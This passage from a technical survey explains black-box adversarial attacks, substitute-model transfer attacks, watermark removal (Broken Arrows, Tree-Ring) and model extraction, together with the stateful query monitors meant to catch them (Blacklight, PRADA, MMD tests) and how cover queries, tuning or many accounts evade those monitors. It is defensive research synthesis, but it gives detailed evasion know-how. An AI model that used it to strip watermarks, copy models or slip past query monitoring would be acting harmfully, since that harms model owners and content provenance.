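| NES with labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

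The comparison is a better test of Blacklight than of the older detector. The detector by Chen and colleagues clears its history after each alarm and needs 50 neighbours to raise the next, so it can flag at most one query in 51, or about 2%. They expected the attacker to lose an account at each alarm, and the rates in the table apply to an attacker who has plenty of accounts.

Blacklight compares each query with 100,000 earlier ones in a few milliseconds. Fingerprints for a million queries take up about 2 gigabytes, but the service still has to clear them from time to time. Li and colleagues estimate that an attacker who stopped at every rejection and waited for a daily reset would need about three years to alter one small photograph.

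A service-wide similarity check can flag harmless queries. If one user uploads a popular photograph and another uploads a slightly compressed copy, the two images' fingerprints may match. A margin monitor would flag neither image as long as the photograph shows a clear example of its class.

Lee and colleagues tested how often Blacklight mistakes similar benign images for an attack. They sent it four kinds of image sequence, with 100 sequences of each kind and 50 images per sequence. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged on ImageNet, with their own detector in the last column.

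| Sequence | Blacklight, recommended settings | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise added | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

With its recommended settings, Blacklight flagged almost every camera sequence. Lee and colleagues then tuned the settings for the highest overall accuracy, which removed the false alarms but made Blacklight miss more than half of the attacks. Settings between these two might have caught more attacks than the tuned ones, with few false alarms.

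The 18 false alarms on unrelated photographs are also more than expected from Blacklight's own tests. If one flagged image was enough to flag a sequence, the false-alarm rate was about 0.4% per image, compared with less than 0.1% in those tests.

Blacklight too is vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, an attack called OARS evaded it and altered 35% of the ImageNet photographs when combined with HopSkipJump, and 55% when combined with the Boundary Attack.

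### Counting near-ties between classes

Boundary Detection, the defence from the previous section, counts near-ties between a network's two most likely classes. It comes from a 2022 paper by Xiu-Chuan Li and three co-authors. The network already computes the class probabilities, so the monitor needs almost no extra computation, and it can run even if users see only labels.

The difference between the two highest probabilities is a better sign that an image is close to the decision boundary than the overall confidence that Boundary Defense uses. With a confidence threshold of 0.3, Boundary Defense would add no noise to an image whose two highest probabilities are 0.45 and 0.44, although the small difference marks it as close. It would add noise to an image with probabilities of 0.28 and 0.05, which does not count as close by this measure.

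Camera stills cause fewer problems for a monitor that counts queries near the boundary than for a similarity check. A thousand nearly identical pictures of an obvious lorry add nothing to the count. But if the camera points at something the network can't classify clearly, nearly every frame may fall near the boundary, and the monitor will flag the account.

Lee and colleagues object that this alarm may come too late, but they did not run Boundary Detection in their experiments. They add that an attacker who has already reached the boundary could finish the attack from another account or with a substitute model.

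The strength of this objection depends on the attack. An attacker who sees scores often starts from the original image and lowers the network's confidence step by step. The objection is sound in that case, because the first near-tie comes just before the misclassification. Label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump reach the boundary at the start, while the image is still far from the original. In the ImageNet tests described earlier, HopSkipJump's median distance shrank more than tenfold between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, so a monitor that raised an alarm during the first thousand would interrupt the attack long before it produced a good result. An early alarm would also interrupt an attacker who needs thousands of boundary points to copy a model, long before they had collected enough.

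### Testing how scores change over time

The order of queries can also reveal an attack. Park and colleagues' 2025 test, described earlier, uses the angles between successive steps. Lee and colleagues use the scores instead, because an attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers. If an attack gradually lowers the network's confidence in the original class, the scores form a trend. Lee and colleagues expect the scores of similar images from an honest source to vary without a pattern.

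Their detector works in two phases. The first phase collects groups of similar queries with a fingerprint check like Blacklight's, but it rounds pixel values more coarsely and adds secret randomness to the rounding. This catches more attacks but also more images from honest users, which the second phase is meant to filter out.

Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector takes the class that the network gave to the first one and lists the probability of that class for every query in the group. It then applies the Ljung-Box test, a standard check for whether values in a sequence depend on earlier ones. For $n$ values, the test computes

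$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h} \frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k},$$

where $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between values that are $k$ places apart and $h$ is the largest gap considered. A large $Q$ means that independent scores would rarely produce such a pattern.

Suppose 15 scores fall by the same amount each time. The correlation between neighbouring scores is 0.8, which gives $Q = 11.7$ with $h = 1$. Independent scores would produce a value this high less than once in a thousand sequences. If the correlation is 0.25, $Q$ is 1.1, and independent scores would produce a value at least this high about 29% of the time. Lee and colleagues raise an alarm when this probability is below 2.5%.

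In a test on ImageNet that mixed attacks with ordinary photographs and camera stills, this detector found nearly all the attack queries, while Blacklight with its recommended settings found 91%. Of the queries this detector flagged, 6% were not attacks, compared with 42% for Blacklight. Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills.

The detector takes longer than Blacklight because it has to collect enough similar queries before testing the scores. On average, it identified an attack within 20 queries on small photographs and 45 on ImageNet. DPAttack, one of the 2026 attacks described earlier, needed about 20 queries per success on commercial services, so it might succeed before the detector identifies it.

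The experiments used only the first 50 queries of each attack. Early in HopSkipJump, the scores change sharply as the attacker bisects towards the boundary. Later, the attacker uses most queries to test large batches of random changes around one point. The scores within such a batch may vary almost independently, so the attack could be harder to detect if monitoring began at that stage.

Honest scores can also follow a pattern. When a car drives slowly past a camera, the network's confidence may rise and fall over many frames. None of the 100 camera sequences caused an alarm, but the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3% per sequence. When Lee and colleagues chose their threshold, about 2% of honest sequences fell below it. If that rate also applied to a camera sending one frame per second, testing every 15 frames would produce about five false alarms an hour.

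Against the first phase, OARS did not succeed on any of the 20 images from each dataset within 50,000 queries. With so few images, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

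## Attacking through a substitute model

All of these defences examine queries sent to the protected model. An attacker can avoid sending most of these queries by searching a substitute model that imitates the target. Machine learning researchers developed this method against image and malware classifiers. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Against Digital Watermarking*, Quiring and Rieck (2018) used it against a watermark detector and argued that a margin monitor would not stop it.

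The attack has three stages:

1. Collect inputs together with the target's answers to them.
2. Train a substitute model to give the same answers.
3. Alter the chosen input step by step, following the substitute's gradient, until the substitute gives the wanted answer with high confidence. Then submit the result to the target.

The attacker owns the substitute, so they can read its scores and compute its gradient exactly, without the queries that HopSkipJump needs to estimate a gradient roughly.

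### Why an approximate copy is enough

The third stage relies on transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another trained for the same task. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured it by computing a change $\delta_x$ that fools model $f$ for each input $x$ in a set $X$, and counting how often the same change switches the answer of another model $f'$:

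$$\Omega_X(f, f') = \big|\{x \in X : f'(x) \neq f'(x + \delta_x)\}\big|.$$

Researchers trained several kinds of model to read handwritten digits. When they trained logistic regression models on separate parts of the data, more than 94% of the digits altered to fool one model also fooled another. For neural networks the figure was at least 49%. Changes often transferred between different kinds of model too. Changes computed to fool a logistic regression model also fooled a support vector machine 91% of the time and a decision tree 87% of the time. Neural networks were the hardest to fool through another kind of model, with rates between 1% and 38%.

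The changes were large in the tests between neural networks, where each pixel could change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Smaller changes would probably transfer less often. But the attack also worked on commercial services. Using only labels from 800 queries, Papernot and colleagues trained logistic regression substitutes for models hosted by Amazon and Google. The altered inputs fooled Amazon's model 96% of the time and Google's 89%.

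A substitute can be useful without agreeing with the target everywhere, because the attacker mainly needs a direction from it. Suppose an attacker's copy of the spam filter computes $4x_1 + 3x_2 - 12$, while the real filter computes $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$. The two boundaries differ in direction by 16 degrees. From the blocked message at $(4, 2)$, the shortest path to the copy's boundary ends at $(2.4, 0.8)$. The real filter gives that point a score of 0.4 and still blocks it. If the attacker keeps going in the same direction, the message gets through after a total distance of 2.08, which is 4% more than the shortest possible distance of 2.

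If the boundary is flat, the distance to it along the substitute's direction is the shortest distance divided by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the shortest path. An error of 60 degrees doubles the distance. A poor substitute therefore requires a larger change to the input, but the attack still succeeds if the attacker goes far enough and can tolerate the damage.

### The Broken Arrows watermark

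Quiring and Rieck attacked Broken Arrows, a watermark for still images that Furon and Bas (2008), in *Broken Arrows*, described for the second Break Our Watermarking System contest. The scheme converts an image into wavelet coefficients, which describe its detail at different scales, and projects them into a secret space of 256 dimensions. This space contains 30 secret directions. To mark an image, the owner pushes its projection towards the nearest of them. The detector reports a watermark if the projection $r$ is close enough in angle to one of the directions $k$:

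$$\frac{|\langle r, k\rangle|}{\|r\|\,\|k\|} \ge \cos\alpha.$$

The marked region around each direction is a double cone, so the boundary is curved. *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes* (Bas and Furon, 2012) gives a false-alarm rate of three in a million for the contest version, so the threshold $\cos\alpha$ is roughly 0.3. For an unmarked image, the cosine with any one direction is typically about 0.06.

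Quiring and Rieck cropped photographs to 128 by 128 pixels and converted them to greyscale. They trained a small network, with hidden layers of 40, 60 and 40 neurons, on 13,050 photographs watermarked with the same key and 13,050 unmarked ones. The unmarked photographs were different pictures, so the attacker did not need the original of any marked image. The attacker did need to know that the watermark sits in the finer detail, because the network received only the coefficients for that detail.

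The network correctly classified 86.8% of photographs from the Dresden Image Database and 75.5% of a hand-picked set of standard test images. Quiring and Rieck attribute the difference to the smoother content of the Dresden photographs, which disturbs the watermark less. They also checked whether the network had only learned that marked images are noisier. Its accuracy did not change when they added a watermark with a different key to the unmarked photographs, so it must have learned something about the original key.

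### Removing the mark

To remove the watermark from an image with coefficients $\tilde z$, Quiring and Rieck look for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_\delta\; c\,\big[Z_w(\tilde z + \delta) - Z_a(\tilde z + \delta)\big] + D.$$

$Z_w$ and $Z_a$ are the substitute's raw scores for "watermark present" and "watermark absent", $D$ penalises changes to the image, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The substitute applies the logistic function to $Z_w - Z_a$ to get the probability that the image carries the watermark. Using the difference in the objective works better than using the probability, which barely changes when it is close to 0% or 100%. For example, lowering the difference from 5 to 4 lowers the probability only from 99.3% to 98.2%, so the penalty $D$ could easily outweigh the gain.

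They tried two versions of $D$: the length of the change, $\|\delta\|$, and the length of the altered coefficients, $\|\tilde z + \delta\|$, which discourages adding fine detail. The first gave better images for 80% of the hand-picked set but only 54% of the Dresden photographs. At each step they used only the signs of the gradient's components, which made the search get stuck less often but led to larger changes.

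They report image quality as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 255,

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMS}},$$

where RMS is the root-mean-square change per pixel. Higher values mean smaller changes, and a drop of 6 decibels means that the change has doubled. The watermark itself had a PSNR of 43 dB, or a change of 1.8 grey levels.

| | Dresden photographs | Hand-picked images |
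|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the substitute | 86.8% | 75.5% |
| Watermarks removed | 225 of 225 | 225 of 225 |
| Average PSNR of the attack | 38.79 dB | 35.60 dB |
| Equivalent change in grey levels | 2.9 | 4.2 |

The attack changed the images about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much as the watermark had. Quiring and Rieck acknowledge that specialised attacks on Broken Arrows damage the images less, but those attacks exploit knowledge of the scheme.

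Removing every mark is a weak test on its own, because a simple median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, also removed them all. Quiring and Rieck enlarged the neighbourhood until the detector no longer found the mark. The filter blurred away details that the substitute attack kept. In two examples from the hand-picked set, it reached 34.3 and 30.4 dB, compared with 36.0 and 36.1 dB for the substitute attack.

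Quiring and colleagues ran an earlier version of the experiment in the 2018 paper that also tested decision trees. The attack removed the mark from all 250 images. The average PSNR was 39.38 dB, but they measured it against the unmarked originals, so the figures are not directly comparable. That version used 40,000 smaller training images and assumed that the attacker had both the marked and the unmarked version of each picture, which is much less realistic because someone who already has the unmarked original has no reason to attack the marked copy.

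### How a copy that is often wrong can remove every mark

The spread-spectrum watermark from the earlier sections helps explain how an attack through a substitute with 75% accuracy can succeed every time. There, the boundary lies 5 standard deviations from typical marked and unmarked signals. If the attacker's estimate of the secret pattern is 82 degrees off, a detector that uses the estimate classifies only about 75% of signals correctly. Subtracting enough of the estimate from a marked signal still removes the watermark, but the change must be about seven times as large as the smallest change that would remove it.

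The substitute's boundary is a poor guide to where the attacker can stop. In this example, a typical marked signal reaches the substitute's boundary after about 2% of the distance needed to cross the real one. Quiring and Rieck therefore continue until the substitute is highly confident that the watermark is gone. These numbers don't apply to Broken Arrows, which has a curved boundary, but the reason for demanding high confidence is the same.

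The substitute's high confidence does not help the attacker if the substitute has learned the wrong distinction. Neural networks have weak spots, where a tiny change to the input produces a confident mistake. An attacker who wants to fool the network itself can use any of them, but Quiring and Rieck point out that a weak spot found only in the substitute is useless against the watermark detector.

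A later attack on Tree-Ring, a watermark for AI-generated images, ran into this problem. Tree-Ring puts a pattern of rings into the random noise an image generator starts from, and the detector estimates that noise from the finished picture. In an earlier attempt, An and colleagues had trained a substitute on marked generated images and ordinary public photographs, but the attack did not fool the detector. They suspected that the substitute had learned to tell generated images from photographs rather than to detect the watermark.

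*A Crack in the Bark* (Lin and Juarez, 2025) got around this by first passing the images through a publicly available encoder, a network that compresses images into the form the generator works in, where the watermark is easier to recognise. The substitute was trained on 7,000 marked images and 7,000 public photographs. Before the attack, the detector gave a random marked image a higher score than a random unmarked one 99.3% of the time. After the attack, this fell to 15.3%, so attacked images usually scored lower than images that had never carried the watermark.

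### Many images with the same key

The substitute can learn the watermark only if many images share the same key. The contest version of Broken Arrows derived its secret from 128 random bits, far too many to guess. But in Bas and Furon's simulations of a simpler scheme with a single cone, the number of guesses needed to find a working key fell sharply once the attacker had a few marked signals. The attacker gets this information from the marked images, so monitoring the detector cannot prevent the leak.

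A neural network usually needs far more examples. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) lists the need for a large collection of marked images as a drawback of attacks through a trained classifier. For a similar attack on an audio watermark, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) used more than 80,000 marked eight-second speech recordings and about as many unmarked ones.

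The owner can make this harder by changing the key often. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) compares Broken Arrows with two recent neural watermarks, using a new key for every image. One of the attacks tested followed the gradient of an image-rating network that had learned nothing about the particular watermark. It was the most effective attack of its kind on TrustMark, one of the neural schemes, but had no effect on Broken Arrows.

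Using a new key for every image is impractical if the detector has to examine images of unknown origin. The detector would have to try every key, and each additional key raises the risk of a false alarm.

Gesny and Giboulot also computed the best possible attack on Broken Arrows for an attacker who has the key. It removed all the marks only when the PSNR fell to about 40 dB. Compared with that, the 2018 averages of 35.60 and 38.79 dB were respectable for an attacker without the key, but the comparison is loose because Gesny and Giboulot used much larger images and a slightly stronger watermark.

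### What a margin monitor would see

Quiring and Rieck argue that margin monitoring "will not work" because the search takes place on the substitute model. Bisecting or walking along the substitute's boundary sends no queries to the target. The attacker also does not need to find the target's boundary precisely, since they aim for a point well beyond the substitute's boundary.

In the first stage, the attacker may send the detector no queries. The labelled images can come from a leak or, as in the attack by Lin and Juarez, from a generator that marks everything it produces. If the attacker does use the detector to label images, the queries can be ordinary photographs. They do not have to be near the boundary, although some other substitute attacks choose training queries there.

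Quiring and Rieck used 26,100 images for training and 11,186 for validation. With the spread-spectrum watermark and a margin of one standard deviation on each side of the boundary, about 3 in 100,000 ordinary queries fall inside the margin, so labelling all 37,286 images would produce about one margin query. For a learned classifier with 2% of honest queries inside the margin, labelling them would produce about 750, but any honest user who sent as many images would have the same share of queries inside the margin.

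The number of queries could still attract attention. Westfeld (2009) reports in *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2* that the contest at first allowed only 30 detector calls per day from each internet address. At that rate, labelling the images from one address would take more than three years. The organisers later lifted the limit so that contestants could try sensitivity attacks.

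However, the attacker only has to label the images once, while a direct attack needs new queries for every image. Gesny and Giboulot allowed 2,000 queries per image for a direct attack on the detector. Labelling 37,286 images therefore takes about as many queries as attacking 19 images directly, and the attacker can then use the substitute on any number of images with the same key.

The labelled images may be less ordinary than this calculation assumes. Quiring and Rieck left out images with weak watermarks (a cosine below 0.45). The detector's threshold is roughly 0.3, so the remaining marked images lay well away from the boundary. An outside attacker can't apply this filter because the detector doesn't reveal the cosine. If the attacker submitted weakly marked images for labelling, some would fall inside the margin, but this would also happen if an honest user checked them.

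The attacker carries out all of the second stage and most of the third on their own computer. They use the target again only when they submit a finished image to check whether the mark is gone.

### When the final checks fall inside the margin

Quiring and Rieck did not run the attack against a margin monitor to test their argument. The decision-tree experiment included a margin monitor, but the attacker there searched the target directly.

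The argument is weakest at the final check. If the detector still finds the mark, the attacker continues the attack on the substitute and checks again. The last image with a detectable mark and the first without one lie on opposite sides of the boundary. If the attacker changes the image only a little between checks, both may lie inside the margin.

In the spread-spectrum watermark example, suppose the monitor raises an alarm when three queries in a batch of 100 fall inside the margin. If each retry moves the image half a standard deviation toward the boundary and then across it, three checks fall inside the margin, so a single image triggers the alarm. If each retry moves the image two standard deviations, only one check falls inside it.

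An attacker with many images could therefore still set off the monitor. To avoid this, an attacker making one margin query for each of the experiment's 450 images would have to spread the checks over 225 batches, or 22,500 queries in total, most of them cover queries. That is still far fewer than the 500,000 queries needed to read the pattern directly under the same monitor.

The image quality that Quiring and Rieck report also depends on repeated attempts. For each image, they tried both versions of $D$, several values of $c$, different step sizes and slightly different starting points, then kept the successful result with the smallest change. An outsider who wanted the same quality would have to check each attempt with the detector. At 20 attempts per image, this would be 9,000 checks for the 450 images. Choosing the smallest successful change also tends to select results that have barely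 crossed the boundary, which are most likely to lie inside the margin. Lin and Juarez similarly suggest repeating the attack with different limits on the change until the result fools the real detector.

An attacker worried about a monitor can make fewer attempts and aim farther beyond the boundary. In the spread-spectrum example, a typical marked signal has to move 6 standard deviations instead of 5 to leave the margin on the other side. This 20% larger change lowers the PSNR by 1.6 dB. Going farther also makes the mark less likely to reappear, which happened in two of the attacked images from the first watermarking contest.

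The substitute shows only roughly where the real boundary lies, so some images will land inside the margin by accident. But a few margin queries among many images look much like those of an honest user with some heavily compressed pictures. Detection is more likely if the attacker checks several versions of the same image, since a similarity check or the alignment test might then link them.

If image quality matters little, the attacker can skip the final check and publish the result. In *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed an attack for someone who has no access to the detector. The attacker trains several of their own watermarking models and looks for one change that defeats them all, hoping it will also defeat the target. *The Efficacy of Transfer-based No-box Attacks on Image Watermarking* (2024) also considers attackers without detector access,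 and says that assuming such access can be unrealistic in practice.

In such an attack, a margin monitor has no queries to count until someone else submits the published image to the detector, and even then it has only one. However, the attacker cannot know beforehand whether the mark is gone, and the alteration may leave other traces. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026), a forensic detector was 98% accurate at distinguishing clean images from images altered by six removal attacks.

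## When substitute-model attacks touch the boundary and how they are detected

An attacker can train a substitute without querying near the target's boundary, but inputs far from the boundary reveal little about its position. Quiring and Rieck stayed away from the boundary but needed 26,100 labelled photographs. Attackers who want to use fewer labels select their queries more carefully, often choosing inputs closer to the boundary, where a margin monitor can count them. Other monitors check whether an account's queries differ from those of honest users, regardless of how close they are to the boundary.

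### The price of staying away

The bisection traced earlier took ten queries to locate a spam filter's boundary to within 0.1 on a segment of length 100. An attacker who labels random points on that segment needs two that fall close together on opposite sides of the boundary. With $n$ points, the gap around the boundary averages about $200/n$, so the same precision takes about 2,000 queries. Seven of the ten bisection queries fell within 2 units of the boundary, but only about 4% of the random ones do, the same share as for honest users who spread their queries evenly.

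*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) compares random and adaptive queries for linear classifiers with $d$ features. To get a copy that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs, an attacker needs on the order of $d/\epsilon$ random queries, but only about $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ if each query can depend on earlier answers. With 64 features and an error of 0.1%, that is about 64,000 random queries or a few hundred adaptive ones, leaving out constant factors.

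Random inputs may not work at all for training substitutes of image networks. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) reports a failed attempt to train substitutes on random noise, which probably failed because noise looks nothing like the images the target was built for. *PRADA* reports a similar result for an attack by Tramèr and colleagues that combines random images with line searches. After 102,400 queries to a digit-reading network, the copy's agreement with it on real digits was only 6.3%.

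Real images work much better. In the same experiments, 500 real digits were enough for 93% agreement, while 2,150 photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign gave 47%. The attacker's main difficulty is then finding suitable images. Lee and colleagues list this as a drawback of substitute attacks, along with the computing power needed to imitate a model trained on a large collection such as ImageNet. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that much of the reported success of extraction comes from the data the attacker already had.

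### Generating inputs from the substitute's gradient

Papernot and colleagues wanted to manage with very few real images, so they used the substitute to make more:

1. Collect a small set of real inputs, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Query the target for their labels.
3. Train the substitute on all inputs labelled so far.
4. Make a new input from each existing one by the rule below, and go back to step 2.

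$$x' = x + \lambda\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla \hat F_c(x)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the class the target assigned to $x$, $\hat F_c$ is the substitute's score for that class, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The rule changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down, in the direction that affects the score most. The set doubles each round, so 100 digits become 6,400 after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues also tried extending only a random selection of inputs in the later rounds, which saves queries.

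"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" describes a test of the attack on a digit reader hosted by the company MetaMind. Starting from 100 digits drawn with a laptop trackpad, the researchers trained a substitute that read only 67% of test digits correctly. Images altered to fool the substitute still fooled MetaMind's model 79% of the time, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Starting from 150 standard test digits instead raised the attack's success rate to 84%.

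The sign of $\lambda$ determines whether the new inputs approach the boundary. A positive step raises the score of the input's current class and moves the input deeper into that class, while a negative step moves it towards the boundary. Papernot and colleagues got better substitutes by switching the sign every few rounds. *PRADA* describes the rule with the opposite sign and reports that the inputs come closer and closer to the substitute's boundary.

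In the previous section, an attacker's copy of the spam filter computed $4x_1 + 3x_2 - 12$, while the real filter computed $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 10$. With $\lambda = -0.5$, the blocked message at $(4, 2)$ moves to $(3.5, 1.5)$, then $(3, 1)$, then $(2.5, 0.5)$. The distance to the real boundary falls from 2 to 1.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The filter lets the last message through, so the next step goes back to $(3, 1)$, and the chain alternates between these two points unless retraining changes the substitute.

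Unlike bisection, these steps don't keep getting closer to the boundary. Each one changes the distance by 0.7, so when a step crosses the boundary, a margin of 0.35 on each side is sure to contain the point before or after it, while a much narrower margin may contain neither. Steps on images can also be large. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a step on a 784-pixel digit can have a length of 2.8. The Boundary Attack fooled a digit network with changes of about 1.7, so a single step may jump over the boundary. A margin monitor would probably count more queries than usual but find no tight cluster.

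### Choosing inputs the substitute is unsure about

Active learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to learn from as few labels as possible by choosing which inputs to label. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used it for extraction. In each round, their attacker generates $k$ random inputs, computes the copy's score for each, and sends the target only

$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_{x \in \{x_1,\dots,x_k\}} |\hat F(x)|,$$

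the input closest to the copy's boundary by score. The attacker adds the answer to the training data and updates the copy. A line search would need several queries to find such a point, but here the search takes place on the copy. For support vector machines with curved boundaries, this improved on the method of Tramèr and colleagues by a factor of 5 to 224. A related method copied a linear classifier with 64 features almost exactly in 900 queries, which would have cost nine cents at Amazon's prices.

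With one feature, the copy's boundary lies about midway between the nearest inputs with different labels, so the attack is nearly the same as bisection. With many features, the queries approach the real boundary only as the copy improves. Suppose both boundaries are flat, pass through the middle of the data and differ by an angle $\theta$. A random input on the copy's boundary is then typically $\sin\theta$ times as far from the real boundary as an ordinary input. The table applies this to a margin that contains 2% of honest queries.

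| Angle between the boundaries | Attacking queries inside the margin |
|---|---|
| 60° | 2.3% |
| 30° | 4% |
| 6° | 19% |
| 1° | 85% |

The monitor would therefore catch an attacker who wants an accurate copy, but only late. An attacker who wants to evade the classifier could stop at 30 degrees, where the change to the input has to be only 15% larger than the minimum, and would by then have made few queries that the monitor counts.

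These shares are calculations for an idealised classifier. There seem to be no published counts of queries that fall inside a margin around the target's boundary, for this selection rule or for gradient-generated inputs.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested a defence that answers each query with a slightly different classifier, so that the answers vary mainly near the boundary. The best active-learning attacks failed against it, but a simple method that learns from random inputs succeeded. An attacker who can make the extra queries can therefore get around both a margin monitor and random answers near the boundary.

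*Marich* (2023) applies active learning to public data instead of generated inputs. It selects the images or texts whose labels should be most informative, and the copied models reached about 60% to 95% of the target's accuracy with 1,000 to 8,500 queries. The queries are real images or texts, but many are probably close to the boundary, so a margin monitor might detect this attack more easily than a test for artificial inputs would.

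### PRADA and its successors

PRADA (2018) measures the distances between one account's queries. For each new query, it finds the account's nearest earlier query with the same predicted class, although it stores only some earlier queries to save memory. The distances between an honest user's queries should roughly follow a bell curve, as distances between random points do. The gradient rule places each new input a fixed step from the one it came from, so an attacker's queries produce many nearly equal distances, which show up as a spike in the curve.

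Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA removes outliers and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic,

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i d_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2},$$

where $d_{(i)}$ are the distances in order of size, $\bar d$ is their mean, and the constants $a_i$ come from the spacing expected under a bell curve. $W$ is close to 1 for a good fit, and PRADA raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold.

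The table shows how many queries each attack made before the alarm. The random-target attack is a variant of the gradient rule that steps towards randomly chosen classes. False alarms are the share of blocks of 50 honest queries that contained at least one alarm.

| Target and threshold | False alarms | Line searches | Gradient rule | Random target | Random colour changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
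| Digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

The 0.1% excludes simulated drivers who sent successive photographs of the same sign, because they caused many false alarms at that threshold. Even at 0.1%, a client who sent 6,000 queries would have about an 11% chance of a false alarm if the blocks were independent.

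Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched from real or random images to generated ones. An attacker with enough real images never has to switch. Cover queries also hide the attack, but each attacking query needs three to ten of them. For example, hiding 1,600 queries to the digit classifier took 14,274 cover queries.

Later attacks avoided PRADA without covers. *ES Attack* (2020) generates its own training images, starting from random noise, and PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 images tested. The copied model classified 92% of digits correctly. According to *D-ADD* (2025), PRADA works against the gradient rule but not against KnockoffNets, which sends real images from unrelated collections, such as pictures of clothes to a digit classifier.

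Several successors compare the inputs themselves with ordinary traffic. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers, to track how a user's queries are distributed in this compressed form. *HODA* (2021) compares how hard the queries are to classify. Its false-alarm rate was below 0.2%, and given enough queries it detected nearly all attacks even when 90% of the attacker's queries were normal samples, a mix that requires ten times as many queries. The exception was KnockoffNets against one image classifier.

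*HODA* also reports that easy samples are very rare among images from outside the target's usual data. Hard-to-classify inputs often lie near a boundary, so a margin monitor might catch attackers who send unrelated photographs. However, difficulty does not directly measure distance from a boundary, and *HODA* does not establish how many such photographs would fall inside a given margin.

For language models, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test windows of 1,500 queries at a time. They convert each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the window $Y$ with past honest queries $X$ by the maximum mean discrepancy,

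$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}.$$

The bars denote averages over pairs, and $k$ is high for queries with similar meanings. If both sets come from the same source, queries are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. The next table gives the share of windows flagged, including results for PRADA and two other extraction detectors adapted to the same task.

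| Detector | Honest traffic | 5% attack | 10% attack | Only attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

The queries from honest users that were used for testing and for setting the threshold came from the same collections, which makes false alarms unusually rare. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* applied an MMD test to a log of real conversations with a chatbot. The test was set to allow false alarms in 1% of weeks but raised them in 11.6%, because people's questions change over time.

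### Natural queries and many accounts

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) considers an attacker with many unlabelled images much like the target's training data. This attacker's queries do not differ from an honest client's, so no detector that looks for unusual inputs can catch them. *The Limits of Query Monitoring* gives an upper bound on how often a monitor can detect such an attack. If a group of honest users behaves exactly like the attacker's accounts in a share $\pi$ of weeks, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ can detect the attack at most $\alpha/\pi$ of the time. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1% and such a group appears in one week out of five, the monitor can detect the attack at most 5% of the time.

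Spreading the queries over many accounts makes detection even harder. In *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), PRADA's detection rate fell to zero when one attacker used many identities. Pooling queries from all accounts let PRADA detect the attacks again, but only about 1% of what it flagged was part of an attack.

A better way to pool accounts is to look for groups whose queries change in the same way. The most robust monitor in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* summarises the topics of each account's queries, compares them with the previous weeks' traffic, and keeps only the direction of the deviation, not its size. Cover queries shrink the deviation but barely change its direction, so accounts that share a goal still deviate in the same direction.

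In tests with 50 attacking accounts, this monitor caught campaigns that used a generated mathematics dataset in every week. When half of the queries were cover queries, it caught 50% to 96%, depending on the test. Its false-alarm rate was at most about 2%, and monitors that judged accounts one by one caught almost nothing. But the attacker controlled at least 14% of the accounts in these tests, and when that share was 2.5% or less, no detector was both sensitive and reliable enough to use. An attacker could also start slowly, so that the monitor learned to treat the campaign as normal. An honest team testing the model with a standard set of questions looked the same as an attacker.

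Evading detection also made the campaigns less useful to the attacker. The researcher trained a small language model on the answers each campaign would collect. With 3,000 queries, answers from the easily detected campaign raised the model's score on a mathematics test by 10.4 percentage points, while answers from campaigns that evaded every detector raised it by at most 4.4. The experiment used only one small model and one test, so the gap could be quite different elsewhere.

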